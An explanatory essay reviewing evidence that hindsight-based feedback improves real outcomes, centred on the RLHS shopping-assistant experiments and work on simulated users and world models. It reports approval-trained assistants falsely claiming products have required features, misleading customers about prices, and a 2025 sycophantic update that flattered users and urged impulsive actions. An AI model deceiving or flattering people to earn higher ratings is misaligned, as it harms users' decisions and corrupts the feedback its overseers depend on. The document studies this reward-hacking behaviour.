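# Standards of evidence for claims that hindsight-based feedback improves real outcomes

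## What does it mean to say that hindsight feedback improves real outcomes?

Hindsight feedback is a rating of an AI assistant's answer, given after the answer's consequences are known or have been simulated. Developers often train assistants instead on ratings that people give while reading the answer. Researchers who favour hindsight feedback claim that it leaves users better off. Whether they are right depends on what happens to users, which is much harder to observe than a rating.

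### How a model learns from ratings

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further rounds of training, one of which, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic method, used at OpenAI. They first trained a model to imitate answers that contractors had written. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt.

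From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training sets the numbers so that the gap between two answers, *a* and *b*, matches the odds that a contractor prefers one to the other:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means that about 73% of comparisons should go to *a*. In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from the starting model. No person rates the answers at this stage, so the assistant's reward is the reward model's estimate of what the contractors would have liked.

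The recipe has since become one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a newer stage that rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics or code. A program can rarely verify advice on what to buy or how to word a resignation letter, so developers still need somebody's opinion of it.

### Why a rating on the spot is a forecast

Suppose a man needs a television that plays 3D films. A shop sells two that do, at $1,807 and $1,475, and one that does not, at $953. He cannot see the specifications, so he asks the shop's AI assistant, which tells him that all three play 3D films and praises the $953 set as a bargain. He buys it and gives the assistant five stars. A week later he tries to watch a 3D film and discovers that the set cannot play it.

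The case is adapted from one in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton paper that proposes training on simulated consequences. In the original, the product data didn't specify whether the cheapest set had 3D capability, but a model trained on immediate ratings described it as 3D-capable anyway.

When the man gave his five stars, he was predicting how the purchase would go, with little to go on except the assistant's answer. Suppose a 3D television is worth $1,600 to him and any other television is worth nothing. An honest answer leads him to buy the $1,475 set, for a gain of $125. After the false answer, he is 95% sure that the $953 set has 3D, so he expects a gain of 0.95 × $1,600 − $953, or $567. He therefore rates the false answer higher, but the set doesn't have 3D and he loses $953.

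Liang and colleagues call the quantity behind the buyer's rating the foresight value, which is the benefit he expects given what he believes after the conversation. Because the conversation shapes his beliefs, a model can earn more reward by making them more favorable without making the purchase any better. They instead want a rating that the model's answer can affect only through what the buyer goes on to do.

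Hired raters are even further removed from the consequences. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to infer what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues at one point asked them to mark outputs as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it took "too much speculation" about how somebody would eventually use the text. Judging helpfulness seems to require the same kind of speculation.

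Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. The television example is a case of harm. The usual test of a trained model, trying it on fresh examples, would not reveal the problem, because new shoppers would give the assistant five stars too. As Lambert points out,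 a model in this position really has improved at the measure, and the fault lies in the measure.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much of this came from the clicks. But in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term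 satisfaction more weight.

Approval-based training means training a model on ratings or comparisons that people give before they know the consequences of its answers. This includes the five stars, the contractors' rankings and the clicks. Hindsight feedback is a rating or reward given after somebody has observed the consequences or a model has simulated them. If the shop had asked the man again two weeks later, his reply would have been hindsight feedback.

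Waiting two weeks for each rating is slow, and letting people come to harm to collect one is worse. Simulated hindsight avoids both problems by using a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, to generate the consequences. The rater then judges the conversation in light of the prediction, for example that the television will arrive but won't play the film. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an imperfect world model. Developers can keep the sales conversation out of the world model's input, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort the prediction. If the argument holds, this removes one incentive to mislead, but the simulated outcomes may still differ from real ones.

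### Four claims

"Hindsight feedback works" can mean any of the following, and each takes more to establish than the one before.

1. Ratings: people judge an assistant more accurately once they know the consequences of its answers.
2. Simulation: a model trained on hindsight ratings gets better outcomes for simulated users than a model trained on approval.
3. Laboratory: it gets better outcomes for people who carry out a task that researchers have set them.
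4. Field: it leaves real users better off when they use it for their own purposes.

The claim about ratings is the easiest to believe, and there is some direct evidence for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared participants who got feedback as they worked with helpful or unhelpful AI advisers with participants who got none. Those with feedback rated the helpful advisers as more reliable and less mistaken. Without feedback, an adviser's helpfulness predicted only how persuasive and how deceptive people found it in conversation, and it predicted none of the ratings when the adviser only gave hints. Among participants with feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints also fell from 29% to 4% over the introductory trials. However, these questions had a true answer and the feedback came within the session, unlike with a decision such as taking out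 a mortgage.

Accurate ratings can still train a bad model. One reason is that hindsight is often partial. Suppose a second buyer values a 3D television at $2,000, and the assistant steers him to the $1,807 set. He is content because it plays 3D films and was worth its price to him, but he never learns that the $1,475 set would also have met his needs. His rating accurately reflects what he knows, yet it rewards the assistant for not mentioning prices. Liang and colleagues show a similar failure, in which a model trained with partial hindsight did not mention a cheaper dishwasher. Rewarding outcomes can also encourage methods that nobody would have approved of in advance.

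*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) considers a judge who knows what happened and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is nearer to the truth. Although the judge labels every pair honestly, the probabilities that best fit the labels depend on which pairs the judge saw and on the judging rule, as well as on the true odds.

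Honest hindsight labels do not guarantee a well-trained model, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a television is equally likely to last one, two or three years. The forecast "two" beats "one" whenever the television lasts two or three years, so it wins two times out of three, and it beats "three" just as often. A model fitted to these results with the Bradley-Terry formula gives two years a probability of 50% and the other lifespans 25% each, although each should be a third. This example concerns the training of world models, not shopping assistants.

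Success in simulation is weak evidence about real people until the training has been tested with them. A language model playing a shopper may believe whatever the assistant tells it, while a real shopper may look up the model number. The false claim would then do less damage than it did in the simulation, and honest training would have less to add. A real shopper may also be so drawn to the price that he ignores an honest warning. The simulation could therefore be wrong in either direction, and adding more simulated shoppers won't show which.

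A laboratory study can use real people and still differ from everyday use in nearly every other way. Liang and colleagues gave their 200 participants a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution". The participants then made a pretend purchase and learned within minutes whether the item qualified. Outside the laboratory, people have vague needs and spend their own money. They return next month, or they give up on an assistant that keeps telling them things they don't want to hear, and then its frankness can't help them. Testing in a live product isn't enough by itself to show that feedback improves real outcomes. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update had real users, but it recorded their clicks, their preferences and how they used the product, not what happened to them afterward.

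The converse implications also fail. A hindsight-trained assistant might help its users merely because the new training happened to make it more cautious, regardless of how accurate the ratings were. So the field claim needs a definition that ties the benefit to the feedback.

### The effect as a formula

The quantity at issue is a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{given the hindsight-trained model}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{given the approval-trained model}\,]$$

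Here chance decides which model each user gets, and the two models are otherwise the same.

*Y* is the real outcome for one user, measured on the same date for everyone. For the television, it could be the value of the purchase minus its price. Every user who received a model needs a value for *Y*, including those who bought nothing and those who closed the window after one line. Counting only buyers would exclude users who decided against a bad purchase because of a frank answer.

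The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over some population, which the researcher has to specify. A positive Δ among television shoppers is no evidence about patients asking about chest pain. Because Δ is an average, it can also be positive while a minority does worse with the new model.

"Given the model" means that users are randomly assigned to a model. If people chose their own, careful shoppers might favour the franker assistant, and careful shoppers would do better with either. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the model they received. Users also count towards the model they were assigned, however little they use it.

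Δ measures the difference between the two groups, so it can be large and positive even when both groups lose money on average. In an invented example with 100 shoppers in each group, 40 of those using the approval-trained model buy the useless $953 set, 40 buy the $1,475 set for a gain of $125 each, and 20 buy nothing, for an average loss of about $331. With the hindsight-trained model, the numbers are 10, 60 and 30, and the average loss is about $20. Δ is then a gain of about $311 per person, but the second group would have done slightly better on average by buying nothing. "Better off" in the field claim therefore means better off than with the other model. A comparison with no assistant would need a third group.

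"Otherwise the same" is the most demanding phrase in the definition. Both assistants should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same number of ratings from the same kind of rater. The reward models should be the same size, the optimisation should run equally long with the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the finished assistants should have the same instructions and safety filters. Comparing a new hindsight-trained assistant with last year's product meets almost none of these conditions. Two training runs of the same method also produce different models, so a single pair of assistants cannot separate the effect of the feedback from random variation between runs.

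Even in a perfectly matched pair, the two raters can know different facts about the product. The rater with hindsight knows that the $953 set cannot play 3D films, and the rater on the spot does not. If the rater on the spot had the specification sheet, he would catch the lie at once, without waiting for any consequences. If "the same" includes what the raters know about the product, Δ measures the value of hindsight; if it doesn't, Δ measures the value of a fact-check.

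## How strong is the best-known experiment on hindsight feedback?

The television example comes from the best-known experiment on hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of shopping assistants, one on the approval of simulated customers and the other on simulated hindsight. They then took one pair and had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Those who used the hindsight-trained assistant ended up with far fewer useless products.

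The experiment is strong evidence that hindsight feedback can stop a small model from lying about what it sells, but much weaker evidence that it improves real outcomes. Nobody spent any money, and the customers whose ratings trained the assistant had learned the same fact that the researchers later used to score the purchases.

Liang and colleagues presented an early version at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Two fuller preprints followed in January and June 2025, and the peer-reviewed paper came out in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

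### How the training works

The researchers call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In the shopping version, it goes like this:

1. A program makes up a scenario with three products, such as three televisions. The assistant gets the full listing. A simulated customer gets a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also sees the prices.
2. The customer, played by Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-70B, talks to the assistant. It reasons in writing and then buys one of the three products or nothing.
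3. A world model, which is Llama-3.1-70B again, produces the consequence, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer goes through the same routine at a second store and then picks the store whose service was more satisfactory.
5. After 10,000 such comparisons, the researchers train the assistant on them in the usual way. They keep another 1,000 for validation.

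The approval-based version leaves out the third step, so the customer picks a store without learning how either purchase turned out. Both versions use the same starting model, kind of rater and number of comparisons, which makes them much better matched than the products in most AI comparisons.

The experiment compares two kinds of AI feedback, and no person rated anything during training in either version. "Approval" here means the approval of Llama-3.1-70B. Liang and colleagues defend the use of AI feedback by citing earlier work in which it gave results similar to human feedback.

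The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small models even in 2025. Fine-tuning one took a day or two on a single graphics card, so another group could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply. The researchers tried both proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO is a common choice for training against a reward model, while DPO adjusts the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons, without a reward model.

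Besides shopping, there are two other advice tasks: recommending a restaurant and recommending an online course. Each of the three tasks has ten categories (kinds of product, cuisines or subjects), and each category has eight attributes and three price bands. For each attribute, the listing can show that the item has the desired feature, show that it doesn't, or leave this unclear, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible profiles per category. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight beat approval in all three settings, so the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to televisions. Still, a diner who wants fresh pasta is much like a shopper who wants 8K resolution, because each has one clear requirement that is either met or not.

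It is less clear how much the world model simulated. In the January 2025 preprint, Liang and colleagues say that their method lacks "any privileged information on real outcomes", but also that after a purchase "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome". In the June version, they changed the second sentence to say that a world model simulates the outcome, but the PPO scores are the same. The two accounts would be consistent if Llama-3.1-70B read the product listing and restated it for the customer. But then the customer would have been learning the truth about the product, and the experiment would provide little evidence on whether invented consequences are good enough.

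### What happened to the simulated customers

The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula, which they call true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item lacks the required feature} \\ 1 & \text{if it has the feature and price is no concern} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the feature and the customer wants the lowest price} \end{cases}$$

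Here *p*<sub>min</sub> is the price of the cheapest item with the feature. In the earlier example, a buyer who chooses the $1,807 television when the $1,475 one also has the feature scores 1,475/1,807, or 0.82. Overpaying by $332 therefore lowers the score by 0.18 compared with the best purchase, while buying a television without the feature lowers it by 2. The formula penalizes mistakes caused by false claims about features much more heavily than mistakes caused by silence about prices.

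These are the averages for Llama-2-7B. The rating is customer satisfaction, which the researchers converted from five stars to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback during training | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Approval | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
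| DPO | Approval | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With partial hindsight, the customer learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the item he bought meets his requirement. With oracle hindsight, he has all the information, including what he could have bought instead.

The approval-trained PPO model earned almost five stars but did its customers a lot of harm. Their average score was −0.71, and no purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing. In one transcript, the customer wanted 8K resolution, but the listing described all three televisions as 4K. The approval-trained assistant told him that two of them had 8K, and he bought the cheaper one. The hindsight-trained assistant told him that none of them did, and he left without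 buying a television.

The approval-trained models also got worse during training, with ratings rising while utility fell. This pattern fits the harmful form of Goodhart's law. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers and raising their scores, while DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons. With hindsight feedback, utility rose during training until it was positive, so the gain doesn't come only from comparison with models that training had made worse.

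An average of 0.18 is better than it may look, because the best possible average is below 1. In scenarios where no option has the required feature, the customer's best choice is to buy nothing, which scores 0. Even oracle hindsight averaged only 0.24.

The version that uses the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the world model is the best evidence that the simulation need not be very good. Llama-2-7B predicted outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size, yet training on its predictions still raised utility from −0.71 to 0.12, which is 93% of the gain with the larger world model. The remaining gap of 0.06 is not much bigger than the reported margins of error, ±0.025 and ±0.041. But a world model in this shop only has to get right whether a product has a feature, which is much easier than predicting whether someone will regret a career change.

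The earlier dishwasher case is the researchers' own example of what partial hindsight can miss. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. The $950 and $770 models both had adjustable racks, and the listing for the $584 model did not make clear whether it did. The approval-trained assistant said the $584 model had them, and the customer bought it. The hindsight-trained assistant said the $950 model was the only one that met his requirement, so he bought it and overpaid by $180.

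The assistant made a false statement about the $770 model, contradicting its own listing, so Liang and colleagues understate the problem when they describe this as withholding information. Like the buyer of the $1,807 television, a customer with partial hindsight would not notice. The researchers accept that such training might still encourage an assistant to deceive people about prices. Oracle hindsight should catch this, but people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The formula also scores this purchase at 770/950, or 0.81, so an assistant could mislead people about prices quite often without much effect on its average score.

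All of these results depend on Llama-3.1-70B behaving like a human customer, which the researchers checked on 10 scenarios from the training set. They had 30 people evaluate each scenario and compared the majority's preferred store with the model's. The two matched in all 10, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

A perfect score on 10 scenarios is encouraging but not very informative. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still get 10 out of 10 about once in 20 tries. Taking the majority also hides how divided people were, since a vote of 16 to 14 counts the same as a unanimous one. The check covered only which store people preferred, so it could not show whether the model gives more stars than people do, and it did not test the world model's predictions.

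### What the theory proves

Liang and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments. One puts the incentive to mislead, described earlier, into symbols. Let *s* be the state of the world, such as whether the $953 television plays 3D films, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well he can expect to do, given both. The values behind the two kinds of rating are then:

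$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[\,EU(s,z)\,] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

In the foresight value, *s* comes from the customer's beliefs *b*, which depend on *z* and therefore on what the assistant has told him. The hindsight value instead takes *s* from the world model *W*, which does not receive the conversation as input.

In the earlier example, the buyer expected a gain of $567 after the false answer and $125 after the honest one. Suppose the world model, given a listing that doesn't specify 3D capability, predicts a 50% chance that the product has it. The false answer is then worth 0.5 × $1,600 − $953, or −$153. That prediction is badly wrong, since the buyer actually loses $953, but it is accurate enough to give the honest answer the higher reward. If the predicted chance were above about 67%, the false answer would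 get the higher reward again. So keeping the conversation out of the world model's input doesn't guarantee that the honest answer is rewarded more.

The other argument is a proof about how much of the future the rater needs to see. Suppose that the consequences arrive in steps, that each step brings a reward between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. A rater who sees the consequences up to step *N* misses everything later. When the rater compares two assistants, the error from the missing part can be at most

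$$\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}(r_{\max}-r_{\min}) = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound starts at 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, and each further step multiplies it by γ. The largest possible difference between two assistants is 20, so at the start the rater might know almost nothing.

The researchers then assume that the rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a factor β for how consistently the choice follows the difference in value. Suppose that β is 1 and that one assistant is really better by 1 point. A rater who saw everything would prefer it 73% of the time. This is what the proof guarantees for a rater who sees less:

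| Steps seen, *N* | Largest possible error | Chance of preferring the better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 23% to 96% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 71% to 75% |

The mathematics behind the bound is sound and quite elementary, but the bound only covers the error from stopping too early. It assumes that the rater correctly adds up everything that has happened so far and that any mistakes are random. Somebody who blames the assistant for bad luck, or who defends a purchase because he made it, doesn't meet these assumptions. The bound also concerns rewards that really occur. If a world model generates the rewards, seeing more steps brings the rater closer to the purchase's value in the simulated world, which is wrong if the simulation is wrong.

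The proof also doesn't show that approval is a bad guide. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary approval-based training as the case *N* = 0, in which the rater ignores the future. But by their own definition, a rater who gives feedback immediately is forecasting the future. That forecast can be very accurate, for example when the rater is an expert who has the listing, and its error is then far below 18. The case against approval therefore depends on the argument about incentives and on the experiments.

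The experiments also do little to test the proof. In the shop, the consequence comes all at once, when the customer finds out about the product. The wait is the same under partial and oracle hindsight, which differ in how much he finds out.

### Truthfulness outside the shop

If hindsight feedback had only taught the assistants to describe televisions correctly, it would be of limited interest. Liang and colleagues therefore gave the shopping-trained models several standard tests without any further training. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, the hindsight-trained models did better than the original models and the approval-trained ones did worse. HaluEval asks a model to judge whether a text contains made-up information. These are the shares of correct judgements for Llama-3-8B:

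| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After approval-based training | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| After hindsight training | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

It is striking that lessons from a pretend shop carry over to unrelated questions at all, but the harm from approval training is larger than the benefit from hindsight training. In question answering, the two trained models are 8 points apart, and 7 of those points come from the approval-trained model getting worse. In summaries, its decline accounts for 7 of the 9 points. Dialogue is the only task where most of the gap comes from the hindsight-trained model getting better. These are yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 0.58 is not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give if the two answers were equally common.

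Liang and colleagues call this "strong out-of-domain generalization", which seems generous for improvements of 1 to 4 points over the original model. The tests also measure whether a model can recognise a false statement, and a model that can may still tell a customer what he wants to hear. The approval-trained assistant did this even though it had access to the listing.

### The study with people

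The study with people is the most important part of the paper because it extends the evidence from the second of the four claims, about simulated users, to the third, about people in a laboratory. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They drew 10 scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and assigned 20 people to each. Within each group of 20, they randomly assigned 10 people to an approval-trained Llama-3-8B and 10 to a hindsight-trained one. They had trained both assistants with DPO, using partial hindsight for the hindsight-trained one.

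Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price, or go straight to a decision. They did not type their own questions, and the assistants' replies had been written in advance. After deciding, each participant rated the service from one to five stars. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

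| Average | Approval-trained | Hindsight-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The study's estimate of Δ is the difference in utility, 0.59. With 100 people in each group and the reported spreads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.80. That range is too narrow because the calculation treats people who read the same prewritten replies as independent and leaves out variation between training runs. Even so, the chance assignment of participants to groups is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

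The averages and spreads also give a rough estimate of what people bought. If every purchase scored exactly −1 or 1, about 47 of the 100 people with the approval-trained assistant bought an item without the required feature, 31 bought a suitable one and 22 bought nothing. With the hindsight-trained assistant, about 6 bought an unsuitable item, 49 bought a suitable one and 45 bought nothing. Allowing for overpayment changes these numbers only a little. By these estimates, about two-thirds of the gain came from people avoiding a bad purchase, and the rest from more people finding a good one. People with the hindsight-trained assistant also did better on average than if they had all bought nothing, which was not true in the invented example with 100 shoppers.

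The two sets of ratings support the first claim, that people judge an assistant more accurately once they know the consequences. Before the reveal, people liked the two assistants equally, and among those who used the approval-trained assistant, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with utility. After the reveal, the approval-trained assistant's average rating fell by more than a star, while the hindsight-trained assistant's stayed the same. These participants did not rate an assistant lower for giving them bad news, though developers might expect people to do so.

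People rated the approval-trained and hindsight-trained assistants equally, but in the simulation approval-trained models got mostly five stars and hindsight-trained ones got noticeably fewer. The exact simulation scores come from Llama-2-7B, so they are not directly comparable with the human ones, but the pattern is very different. Approval-based training seems to have taught the assistant habits that Llama-3.1-70B rated highly but that impressed people much less. An assistant trained on the approval of real people might have learned different habits, perhaps less harmful ones. If so, the experiment overstates how much hindsight feedback would improve on the approval-based training that companies use.

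In the prewritten replies shown to participants, the approval-trained assistant made things up in 8 of the 10 scenarios, by the researchers' count, and the hindsight-trained one in none. It is hardly surprising that people choose better products when they are given accurate information about them. The interesting finding is that one kind of feedback led to false claims and the other didn't, but the study with people tests this on only 10 scenarios and one pair of trained models.

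The outcome measure is also very close to what the training rewarded. During training, the simulated customer found out whether the product met the requirement. Utility, hindsight ratings and returns all depend mostly on that same fact, so the last three rows of the table are closer to one result than to three. If the hindsight-trained assistant had talked people into buying televisions that were too big for their living rooms, neither the training nor the scoring would have detected it. The experiment also can't separate the value of hindsight from the value of a fact-check.

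The purchases were also simulated. Real shoppers might check a false claim before paying, which would shrink the difference. But the difference could also be larger, because returning a television in the study takes only a click, while a real buyer may be unable to return it. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is therefore unknown.

The rules for excluding participants would be easier to trust if the researchers had recorded them beforehand. They asked participants to explain their ratings in two sentences, read the explanations themselves, and removed people whose explanations were not reasonable. They also removed people who finished in under 90 seconds, although they had expected the study to take five minutes. Both rules were applied after random assignment and could have affected the groups differently. For example, somebody who hears that the cheapest television does everything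 may decide quickly and have little to explain. The June 2025 preprint doesn't mention preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the researchers set these rules before or after seeing the data. The rules probably don't explain the gap of 0.59, because they would have to remove a great many people from one group to produce it, but they could have changed its size.

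## Can simulated or recorded outcomes stand in for real ones?

No participant in Liang and colleagues' experiment took a television home. Following real buyers for months is slow and expensive, so researchers can instead simulate what happens after the advice or use records of what happened to people in the past.

Simulated or recorded outcomes can be good enough to train on but not to settle whether users end up better off. Simulated outcomes have led to real improvements in AI research, where researchers kept running real experiments to correct the predictions. The evidence on simulated people is less encouraging. Recorded outcomes require no simulation, but they can make a useless policy look excellent.

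### Three kinds of error

A simulation can get the consequences of a purchase wrong, for example by predicting that an ordinary television will play 3D films. It can also get human behaviour wrong, for instance by modelling a shopper who never checks a claim or returns a product. Training can exploit these errors by reinforcing answers that the simulation rates too highly.

Exploitation is a problem even for a simulator with no overall bias. Suppose that 100 possible answers are equally good, and that the simulator's estimates of their value have random, normally distributed errors that average zero. The answer with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and training makes that answer more likely. So a simulator's accuracy on ordinary conversations doesn't show how accurate it will be on the conversations that training leads to.

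Most advice also has consequences that are harder to predict than whether a television in Liang and colleagues' shop had the right feature.

### How well can models predict consequences?

AI research is a good place to test predictions, because anyone with enough computing power can run the experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 records of real experiments. Each experiment changed how a language model was trained or run and measured the gain or loss. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of experiments it had not seen, then compared the predicted ranking with the real one using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

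Across five research settings, the average correlation was 0.51 when the model relied on its general knowledge and 0.77 when the researchers also supplied records of other experiments from the same setting. In one setting, where they tried 13 language models, the worst model with records beat the best one without them. A world model for consumer advice might benefit just as much from records of what happened to real customers, but these are harder to collect than the results of computer experiments.

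Records of experiments run under different conditions can mislead. One of the settings, Nanochat, already used Muon, an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts a model during training). A simple method that averages the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the score by 0.018, but the variant actually worsened it by 0.036. Most of the similar experiments had shown gains, but they had started from different training recipes. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

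A developer can also spoil an accurate world model by training it on true statements, because the Bradley-Terry formula can distort probabilities, as the earlier television example showed. Suppose a television lasts either one year or three, with equal chances. The forecast "two" is closer to the truth than "three" when the television lasts one year, and closer than "one" when it lasts three. A truthful judge therefore prefers it in half its comparisons, and the other two forecasts also win half of theirs. The formula then gives each forecast a probability of one third, even though "two" never comes true.

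*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* reports the same effect on a larger scale. In the simulated task, a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch. Friction, delay and position errors varied, and the researchers ran all 80 combinations for each situation, so they knew exactly how often each of 12 outcomes occurred. Their language model initially estimated the danger well, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points in new layouts. They then trained it further on a truthful judge's comparisons.

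With the Bradley-Terry formula, 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability moved onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. More comparisons didn't help, because the formula's best fit was itself wrong. With the same comparisons, a formula that takes the judge's rule into account put no more than 1.4 points on such outcomes. In the television example, "one" can beat "two" under that rule only if the set lasted one year. Since "one" and "three" each win half of their comparisons with "two", the second formula would leave no probability for a lifespan of two years.

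The effect on the robot's decisions was smaller. With the safety threshold that suited the original model, the retrained model wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but this required knowing the true outcomes. Part of the misplaced probability had gone to physically impossible accidents. With these excluded, about 29 percentage points of probability still went to outcomes that didn't occur, but the average harm to decisions fell below one percentage point.

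The experiment used one simulated task, one small language model and one judge, so it doesn't show how large the distortion would be for a world model that predicts how people fare after taking advice. But the mathematics isn't specific to robots. Developers who have recorded outcomes can avoid the problem by training the world model on them, which worked well in the same experiment.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

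A perfect prediction of what a television can do is of little use if the simulated buyer is unlike any real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. Both groups played airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents, and dealt with the same agent.

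The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. These models gave more information at the start than people did, and they didn't push back as people do when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it act more like the people they had observed, and its overall resemblance to them fell.

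Two assistants can still be compared fairly using simulated customers who are too easy to deal with, if both benefit equally. But if one assistant is better with confused or impatient people, the simulation hides that advantage. The participants were also playing a role, so real customers with a cancelled flight might differ from the simulated ones even more.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the database ends up in the expected state. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people weren't necessarily right, since they answered immediately after the conversation and the database is closer to an outcome. But an automatic check can also reject a good solution, and this version of τ-bench has known faults,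 so the value of a simulated outcome depends on the rule for deciding success.

For hindsight feedback, the most relevant question is whether practice with simulated users helps an assistant with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated users they practiced with. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. AI judges scored the conversations, and the scores served as the reward.

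The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. At every turn, the participants chose the reply they preferred.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user (of 100) | Score with user trained on real messages (of 100) | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
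| Trained with user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

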